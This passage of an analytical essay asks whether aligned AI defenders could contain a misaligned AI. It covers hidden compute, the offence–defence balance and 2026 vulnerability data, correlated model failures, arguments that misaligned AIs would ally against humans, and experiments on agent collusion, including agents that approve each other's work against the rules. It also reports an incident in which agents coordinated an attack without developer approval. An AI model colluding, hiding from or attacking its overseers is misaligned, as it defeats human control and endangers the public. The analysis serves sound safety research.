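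Growth on that scale would be very hard to hide, because the owners of large data centres would notice the missing capacity. But the system might not need a third of the world's computing power. Chan and colleagues estimated that one leading developer could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and a thief with a copy of the model and a small part of that hardware could still run thousands. Human accomplices could rent the machines in their own names, and the authorities might see only an ordinary business.

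In a 2022 introduction to AI safety that Max Ra quotes, the researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that out-of-control systems have an advantage over aligned ones. They can steal, lie and cause blackouts or pandemics, and they don't have to coordinate many people with different aims. Aligned systems mostly can't use these methods, because the people who direct them have to obey the law and wouldn't want such harm anyway.

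The limits on a defence depend on who runs it. A security company can protect its clients' computers but usually can't enter anyone else's. Police have wider powers, but generally need grounds to suspect a crime and have to stop at the border. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war. All of them may lack legal grounds to intervene against a system that gains power by lawful means, such as persuasion and trade. The misaligned system's owner may also object, either because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over.

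Defenders also need consent for much of their ordinary work. They can write a fix for a flaw, but the computer's owner has to install it. Proposals to monitor data centres more closely may meet objections from customers who don't want anyone to inspect what they run.

Legal limits are a serious handicap for defenders, but operating lawfully also has advantages. Lawful defenders can buy chips openly, hire whomever they like, share evidence with the authorities and ask the public for help, while a system in hiding has to give up any opportunity that might expose it. Governments could also widen defenders' powers in an emergency, but it isn't obvious that removing legal limits would make people safer, because an AI with permission to enter any computer in the world would be extremely dangerous if it turned out to be misaligned itself.

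### When more investment helps the defence

The offence–defence balance, an idea from the study of war, describes how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for other things, including the extent of the damage. A defence could cost little compared with the attack and still allow a rare catastrophe.

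A single ratio suggests that $6 million would be just enough to overcome a $2 million defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this needn't be true, because the balance can shift as both sides invest more. One of their examples concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D, the expected number of zero-days is

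A · (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens with 100 flaws when the two sides put in equal effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more effort helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Past the halfway point, it helps the defender, who has fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where a larger army can eventually cover the whole border. They argue that this pattern appears whenever four conditions hold: a fully defended point is safe, enough investment can fully defend every point, a smaller investment leaves gaps that an attacker can use, and the attack fails if it fails at every point.

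The formula also shows why a large advantage in resources may not be enough. Suppose the defender always finds 99 flaws for each one the attacker finds. If the system has 100 flaws, the attacker's first find has only a 1% chance of being a zero-day. If it has 10,000, the chance is 99%. If both sides then find fifty times as many flaws in the larger system, about 25 of the attacker's 50 will be zero-days. The ratio of resources is the same in all three cases, but the defender's protection depends on how close it has come to finding every flaw.

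This model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers write new code all the time, and they now write much more of it with AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defence to win in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also assumes that each side's discoveries are random and independent. If both sides use similar AI tools, they'll probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. But a misaligned system more capable than its opponents could find flaws they would miss however long they searched.

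In other kinds of conflict, the balance may never shift to the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is missiles fired at a ship. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, about 3 missiles get through when 10 are fired, and about 30 when 100 are fired. The defender could reverse this only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might manage it, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

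### A hundred weak points

An attacker can choose where to strike, so a defender has to protect every weak point. Suppose there are 100 weak points, each with an independent 99% chance of withstanding attack. The chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each has a 99.9% chance, the overall chance rises to about 90%, and reaching 99% overall would require 99.99% at each point. With 1,000 points at 99.9% each, the overall chance would again be about 37%.

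If all hundred points run the same software and depend on the same flaw staying hidden, they are not independent. The chance that they all hold may then be as high as 99%, but in the other 1% of cases they all fail at once. For a catastrophe that people could never recover from, a 1% chance of losing every point may be worse than a good chance of losing one.

Losing one point also needn't mean losing the conflict. A second, independent defence can help a lot even if it is much weaker than the first. If it stops 90% of the attackers who get past the first, the chance that each point holds rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance that all hundred hold rises from 37% to 90%.

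Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, worked out how far such layers can go. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

If an attack must get through ten layers of defense, and each layer independently fails half the time, a hundred attempts have about a 9% chance of producing at least one success. With twenty layers, attackers need about a hundred thousand attempts for the same chance. Doubling the layers therefore offsets a thousandfold increase in attempts, which is encouraging if the main danger from AI is a flood of attacks.

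Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop, because once they defeat a layer, it stays defeated while they work on the next. The layers then only delay them, and defenders have to catch them before the last layer falls. In Lohn's example, an attacker needs about 20 attempts to break each of 15 layers, and defenders detect 5% of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is under 5%.

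That result depends heavily on detection. With the same layers and a detection rate of 1%, a single attacker has about a 6% chance of success, and at least one of a hundred attackers would almost certainly succeed. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell one another what they have learned, for fear that defenders are listening, but copies of one misaligned system would probably share everything. Layers are still a good defense, but they work better against many mediocre attackers than against one that is unusually good at avoiding notice.

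### What the software flaws of 2026 show

In 2026 AI greatly increased the number of known software flaws, which makes cybersecurity the best available test of these arguments. Public catalogues give each newly disclosed flaw a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports one count of 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 the day before, and one of its researchers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic accounted for only 442 of the flaws, or about 0.5%. Many other researchers and companies found the rest, so defensive searching is already a large collective effort.

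Several figures favour the defence. In VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the ratio of flaws newly known to be exploited to flaws published fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers were known to have used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in the two previous years. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than attack.

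But the share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit rises. According to the technology news site The Next Web, the number of exploited flaws grew 10% over six months while the number of published ones grew 45%, which lowers the share by about a quarter. Other sources report faster growth in exploitation. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws were up 37% from a year earlier, while published flaws were up 105%. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%.

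The surge after June makes the picture less favourable to defenders. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or 1.4% of those published, which implies that about 35,000 were published. Nearly twice as many followed by mid-November, and VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%. If that is right, attackers had used roughly 1,400 flaws by then, and their monthly rate had more than doubled since the first half. The slower growth of the government list suggests that this estimate may be too high, but exploitation clearly increased. VulnCheck also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

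There is less evidence about repairs, because the catalogues count disclosures, not fixes. Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month before June. CyberScoop reports 206 flaws in the June update and 622 in July, and by October the number was 1,415, one of which attackers had already exploited. So one very large company can produce fixes more than ten times as fast as it did a few months earlier. These figures don't show whether customers install the fixes. One update can fix many flaws at once, but some organisations can't update without testing their own software first. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises security teams to decide what to fix first based on evidence of exploitation, their own exposure and the harm an attack would do, because severity scores are not enough.

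The low share of exploited flaws may be due more to attackers' limited capacity than to defenders' work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that there are more flaws than attackers can exploit. A misaligned AI running thousands of copies of itself might not have that limit, and it wouldn't need to search for flaws that had been published but not fixed. The figures also include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

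Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security arm, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts such a leveling off as a defender approaches full coverage, but it could also mean only that today's tools have found everything they can. So far, the record is fairly good evidence that AI-assisted searching hasn't given ordinary attackers an overwhelming advantage, but much weaker evidence about an attacker more capable than the defenders.

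### Biology and physical infrastructure

Defenders may have a harder time in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage, and adds that AI may increase that advantage. One reason, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model, in which case having the better AI would give defenders little protection.

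Protecting people from a new disease also takes much longer than fixing software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Scientists have to design a vaccine, test it and manufacture it, and then people have to agree to take it. AI could shorten the design stage to almost nothing, but the other work would still take months. And no one can remove the weaknesses of the human body the way programmers remove a flaw from code.

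However, some biological defences work even if nobody knows what the attack will be. Clean indoor air and good protective equipment reduce the spread of many diseases, including new ones. With enough of both, defenders might get close to the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. They would have to build and distribute this equipment in advance, and most of it would sit idle if no attack came.

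Physical infrastructure falls somewhere in between. Power stations and water systems depend on software, so better code would help protect them, but much of their equipment stays in service for decades and operators can rarely shut it down for updates. Large replacement parts can take months or years to arrive. However, engineers can run some equipment by hand and disconnect it from outside networks. A misaligned system would also have a reason not to destroy power stations and chip factories, because it would need electricity and chips from them at least until it had its own supplies.

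Strength in one of these areas can't make up for weakness in another if the attacker needs only one success. Suppose, for illustration, that the defence has a 95% chance of holding in cybersecurity, 90% in infrastructure and 60% in biology, and that the three are independent. The chance that all three hold is about 51%. Perfect cybersecurity would raise it only to 54%, while raising biology to 90% would bring it to 77%. Aligned systems might have most of the computing power and still lose if they used it mainly on software, where it is easiest to use. But extra research in biology also carries a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defences can speed up the development of new threats.

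## Whether the defenders would stay aligned and act together

Several AI systems can restrain a misaligned one only if they don't become misaligned along with it. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these failures are independent, the chance that more than half the systems are misaligned is about 0.015%. If all ten always fail together, that chance is 10%, even though each system is no more likely to fail.

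Independence also makes it more likely that at least one system is misaligned. If each of ten systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned, that probability is 65% when they fail independently and 10% when they all fail together. But a group of independent systems will rarely be misaligned as a whole. Independence is therefore better only if the aligned systems can contain the misaligned one, which depends partly on the offence–defence balance.

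Even a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one flaw makes all ten systems misaligned, and the rest of each system's 10% risk is independent. A majority is then misaligned about 1% of the time, nearly 70 times as often as with full independence. Adding systems wouldn't help, because even with a thousand there would still be a 1% chance that the flaw makes all of them misaligned.

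### What makes systems fail together

Many AI systems share a basic architecture and much of their training data, and are built on the same base models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues suggesting that automated systems that make decisions about people tend to exclude the same individuals when they are built from the same pretrained components.

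Copies of one model make very similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, ten agents have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (70.2%).

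Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and similar architecture as possible causes.

But some of that correlation would appear even between independent forecasters. Suppose two good forecasters each give a 90% chance to the same events, and 90% of those events happen. Both will be badly wrong about the 10% that don't happen. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

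Forecasting errors are also only indirect evidence about misalignment, since two models can misjudge the same election and still have different goals. They matter more for detection, because if several models check a suspicious system and all miss the same warning sign, their agreement will look reassuring. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that a failure shared by every agent can be impossible to tell apart from genuine agreement.

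Self-improvement could link systems more strongly than shared data does. In the extreme case Ord warns about, one unaligned AI corrupts all its successors, but descent from a few common ancestors would also be dangerous. Suppose two systems each build five of the ten defenders, each has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, and each passes any misalignment on to the defenders it builds. All ten defenders are then misaligned 1% of the time, and at least half of them 19% of the time. If developers use a rival's model to write their training code, their systems may have fewer independent ancestors than there are developers.

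### Why misaligned systems might ally

Systems that are misaligned for different reasons would probably have different goals. Some people therefore hope to play them off against one another, for example by rewarding any system that exposes another's plans.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail. Its more technical arguments start from the idea that reasoners think more alike as they get better, because there is usually one best way to reach a given goal from a given position. Very capable systems could therefore predict one another and cooperate without communicating. If they could also check one another's goals by reading code, they could agree to build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their goals, and give it everything they had taken from people. People couldn't join the deal, because they can't verify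 an AI's goals or prove their own.

The essay calls these arguments plausible but unnecessary, and relies more on the speed of negotiation. It gives the example of a tribe that tries to exploit the hatred between two colonial powers. The powers understand each other far better than they understand the tribe, and they meet far more often. Each time the tribe makes one of them an offer, the other hears of it and makes a better one, until the two agree to divide the territory.

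Yudkowsky similarly argued, in an exchange with Drexler, that advanced systems could cooperate without similar goals, as long as each could model the others' thinking well enough to know that they would keep their side of a deal. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal, and he doubts that anyone could reliably build such a pair. The cooperation also wouldn't have to last, because two systems that expected to fight each other eventually could still prefer to remove people first.

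Such a deal is more attractive when it is more likely to succeed. Suppose two systems plan to take over and divide everything equally. If the plan has a 90% chance of working, each system expects 45% of the total on average, and people would have to promise an informer more than that. If the plan has a 10% chance, each expects only 5%, and a promise of 6% would be enough, provided the informer believed it. Strong defences lower the chance of success, so they make alliances less likely to form as well as less dangerous.

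The claim that better reasoners think increasingly alike has little experimental support so far. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by making the same choice without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family did especially well together. But giving a model more time to reason didn't improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. Today's models may be too weak for the claim to apply, but these results suggest that their coordination comes more from similar training than from good reasoning.

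The argument from negotiation speed is more convincing, but it assumes that people have no capable AI on their side. A commenter on the essay objects that partly aligned systems would have a reason to ally with one another, since they all care somewhat about people, whereas misaligned systems would share no such aim. The commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The comparison is loose, since the Soviet Union fought with the Allies without sharing their political values, but it is a reason not to assume that every AI would be on the same side.

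### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

In 2022, Drexler disputed the claim that very capable AI systems would inevitably collude. He argued that collusion is easiest when the participants are few and similar, can communicate freely, and can watch one another's actions over many rounds. It also helps if the plan can work without everyone's support and if all the participants know that these conditions hold. Developers can often avoid these conditions by using many different systems with conflicting tasks, limiting what passes between them, and having some check the work of others.

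Having many systems helps most when any one of them can ruin a plot by exposing it. If each of 20 systems has an independent 10% chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret only 12% of the time. If the 20 are copies that would all make the same choice, it stays secret 90% of the time. Drexler accepts that for some purposes developers should treat several copies as a single source of information.

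Drexler claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion. This is a reasonable answer to the argument that collusion is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the defenders people would need. Drexler had in mind systems that answer separate questions and know little about one another, whereas defenders against a misaligned AI would have to exchange warnings, watch networks for months and respond together. The free communication and repeated contact that help them defend would also make it easier for them to collude.

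### What experiments on collusion have found

Experiments with pricing agents partly support Drexler. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. The agents could see past rounds' results but couldn't talk to each other. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

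| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both seeking long-term profit | 22% |
| Two, one of which seeks only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two, one of which has less market data | 7% |
| Two, one running a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Different aims and unequal information weakened collusion, and five sellers hardly colluded. But three sellers raised prices more than two did, so adding sellers didn't always weaken collusion. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Defenders with different capabilities might fall into the same pattern, with weaker systems deferring to a strong one that is misaligned.

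In another experiment, larger groups colluded more. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of the same model a four-question quiz. For each question, half the copies had the answer in their private notes. The rules forbade sharing answers, but all the copies could write on a public wiki. They could find a page there only by guessing its exact title. A copy counted as colluding if it lacked an answer, read it on another copy's page and used it. Averaged over five models, copies colluded in 17% of possible cases in groups of two, 39% in groups of 16 and 56% in groups of 128.

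The results probably differ because one uncooperative member matters more in a market than in the quiz. A single seller that cuts its price can spoil the arrangement for everyone. In the quiz, a copy needs to find only one other copy that posted the answer, so each extra copy improves its chances. Both situations could arise in a real conflict. Adding systems makes a plot harder to keep secret but also makes it easier for a misaligned system to find the few partners it needs.

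Mixing models reduced collusion in the quiz, because copies of different models tended to choose different page titles. Groups split evenly between two models colluded less than the average for groups of either model alone. The difference was 15 percentage points with four copies, 11 with eight and 6 with 16, so the benefit of mixing may be small in very large groups. More capable models didn't collude more, and two recent Claude models almost never did, even without the rule. The quiz tests whether agents will break a rule to get answers, so it is weak evidence of whether they would join a plot against people.

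Collusion can also outlast the rewards that encouraged it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's coding work. The rules let an agent approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete record, but the agents' messages were too short to include it. Rewards usually favoured approval, and the pairs learned to approve anyway. After Cahyono stopped the rewards and told the agents, the pairs still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model.

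Replacing one agent didn't reliably end the collusion. If the rewards continued and the new agent ran a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new, it appeared that quickly in only 38 of 90. Erasing both agents' memories when the rewards stopped ended the collusion completely.

However, these agents were coping with a rule they couldn't satisfy, not trying to get bad work approved. When Cahyono let agents that had been colluding send complete records, they approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The experiment is better evidence that bad habits can spread to new members of a group of defenders than that the members would conspire.

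Communication seems to help agents collude, but collusion does not always increase their profits. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message one another, yet the more collusive groups often earned less. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that most evidence on such behaviour comes from simulated markets and that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market.

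At least one serious case has occurred outside the laboratory. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages without their developer's approval, and about 700 joined an attack on another AI company. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". All the agents came from one developer, and neither this case nor the experiments tested whether systems with different long-term goals would make and keep a deal against people, so the strongest form of the alliance argument still rests on theory.

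### Who pays for the defence

Aligned systems could also fail to act together because their owners don't want to pay for the defence. Much of it is what economists call a public good, since a developer that helps to stop a misaligned AI protects its rivals too.

Suppose there are ten developers, and each can spend $100 million on a shared defence. Each contribution prevents $30 million of expected losses for every developer. If all ten contribute, each avoids $300 million of expected losses and pays $100 million, so each is $200 million better off. But a developer that refuses while the other nine pay is $270 million better off. Each therefore does best by refusing, whatever the others do, but if they all refuse, nobody gains anything.

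The problem is smaller if one developer has a lot to lose. If contributing would save the largest company $120 million, it should contribute even if nobody else does. Some defensive work also needs only one company to pay for it, because a company that fixes a flaw in widely used software can give the fix to everyone.

Other defensive work is only as good as its least careful participant. If each of ten developers has an independent 95% chance of preventing the theft of its model, the chance that no model is stolen is about 60%. A developer that raises its own chance to 99% raises the overall chance only to about 62%, so it may see little reason to pay for better security.

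### Aligned systems that still cause harm

Competition could make a collective harmful even if each member does what its owner wants. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes such outcomes in stories of human extinction that no single person or AI causes. A robust agent-agnostic process continues more or less unchanged whichever agents carry out its parts. Critch's most obvious examples are wars and economies. In one kind of extinction story, automated companies trade more and more with one another until they no longer need anything from anyone else.

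The process can continue because competitors replace any company that holds back. Suppose companies that take care to avoid harming people grow by 20% a year and careless ones grow by 40%. If the careless ones start with 1% of the economy, they have about half of it after 30 years, even though no company has changed its behaviour. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, this would take three years.

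One objection is that an aligned company could automate and trade as efficiently as others, and its shareholders would still own what it produced and could spend their wealth to protect themselves. This objection is strong if the harm falls on the owners, but weaker if it falls on other people, as with pollution. Every system could then serve its owner faithfully while people as a whole became worse off, and no owner could solve the problem by stopping alone. Governments or the companies would need to agree on common limits, because aligning each system with its owner would not be enough.

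### A defensive coalition and its dangers

A coalition with the power to enforce its rules could deal with free-riding by charging every member for the defence, and with harmful competition by holding careless companies to the same standards as careful ones. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* describes a group of coordinated defensive systems that might amount to what the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan". The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which argues that people need a powerful sovereign to keep them from fighting one another.

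According to AISafety.info, the plan requires reliably aligned defenders, which developers don't yet know how to build. It also requires a lasting advantage over any unaligned AI, which is harder to keep if making a system safe makes it slower or more expensive. A coalition that met both conditions might gain uncontested power and permanently prevent misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe, but this would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

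How dangerous the coalition is depends partly on how it makes decisions. Take the original ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned:

- If any member can use the coalition's full powers alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one misaligned member can abuse them.
- If every member must agree, there is the same 65% chance that at least one misaligned member can block a defence.
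- If six members must agree, misaligned members have enough votes to abuse the powers about 0.015% of the time and enough to block a defence about 0.16% of the time.

Majority rule looks very safe on these figures only because the members are independent. If they put their chips under one authority and all run the best available model, the chance that the coalition is misaligned returns to 10%. Members can reduce this danger by staying separate and giving the coalition only narrow powers, such as shutting down stolen copies of a model, but decisions would be slower and members would get less use out of the best model.

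Even if the AI were reliable, the people directing it could still be dangerous. A system that does exactly what they want would also help them suppress political opponents or exclude new companies, and they could describe either as defence. Courts and legislatures could forbid such uses, but they would need some way to enforce their decisions against a coalition that controlled most of the world's capable AI.

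Voting also protects members only if they have comparable power. If two companies control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, as Patel expects, a vote among ten members will have little effect unless those two accept the result. If each company's system has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, there is an 18% chance that exactly one is. Two equal members would then have no majority to settle a dispute.
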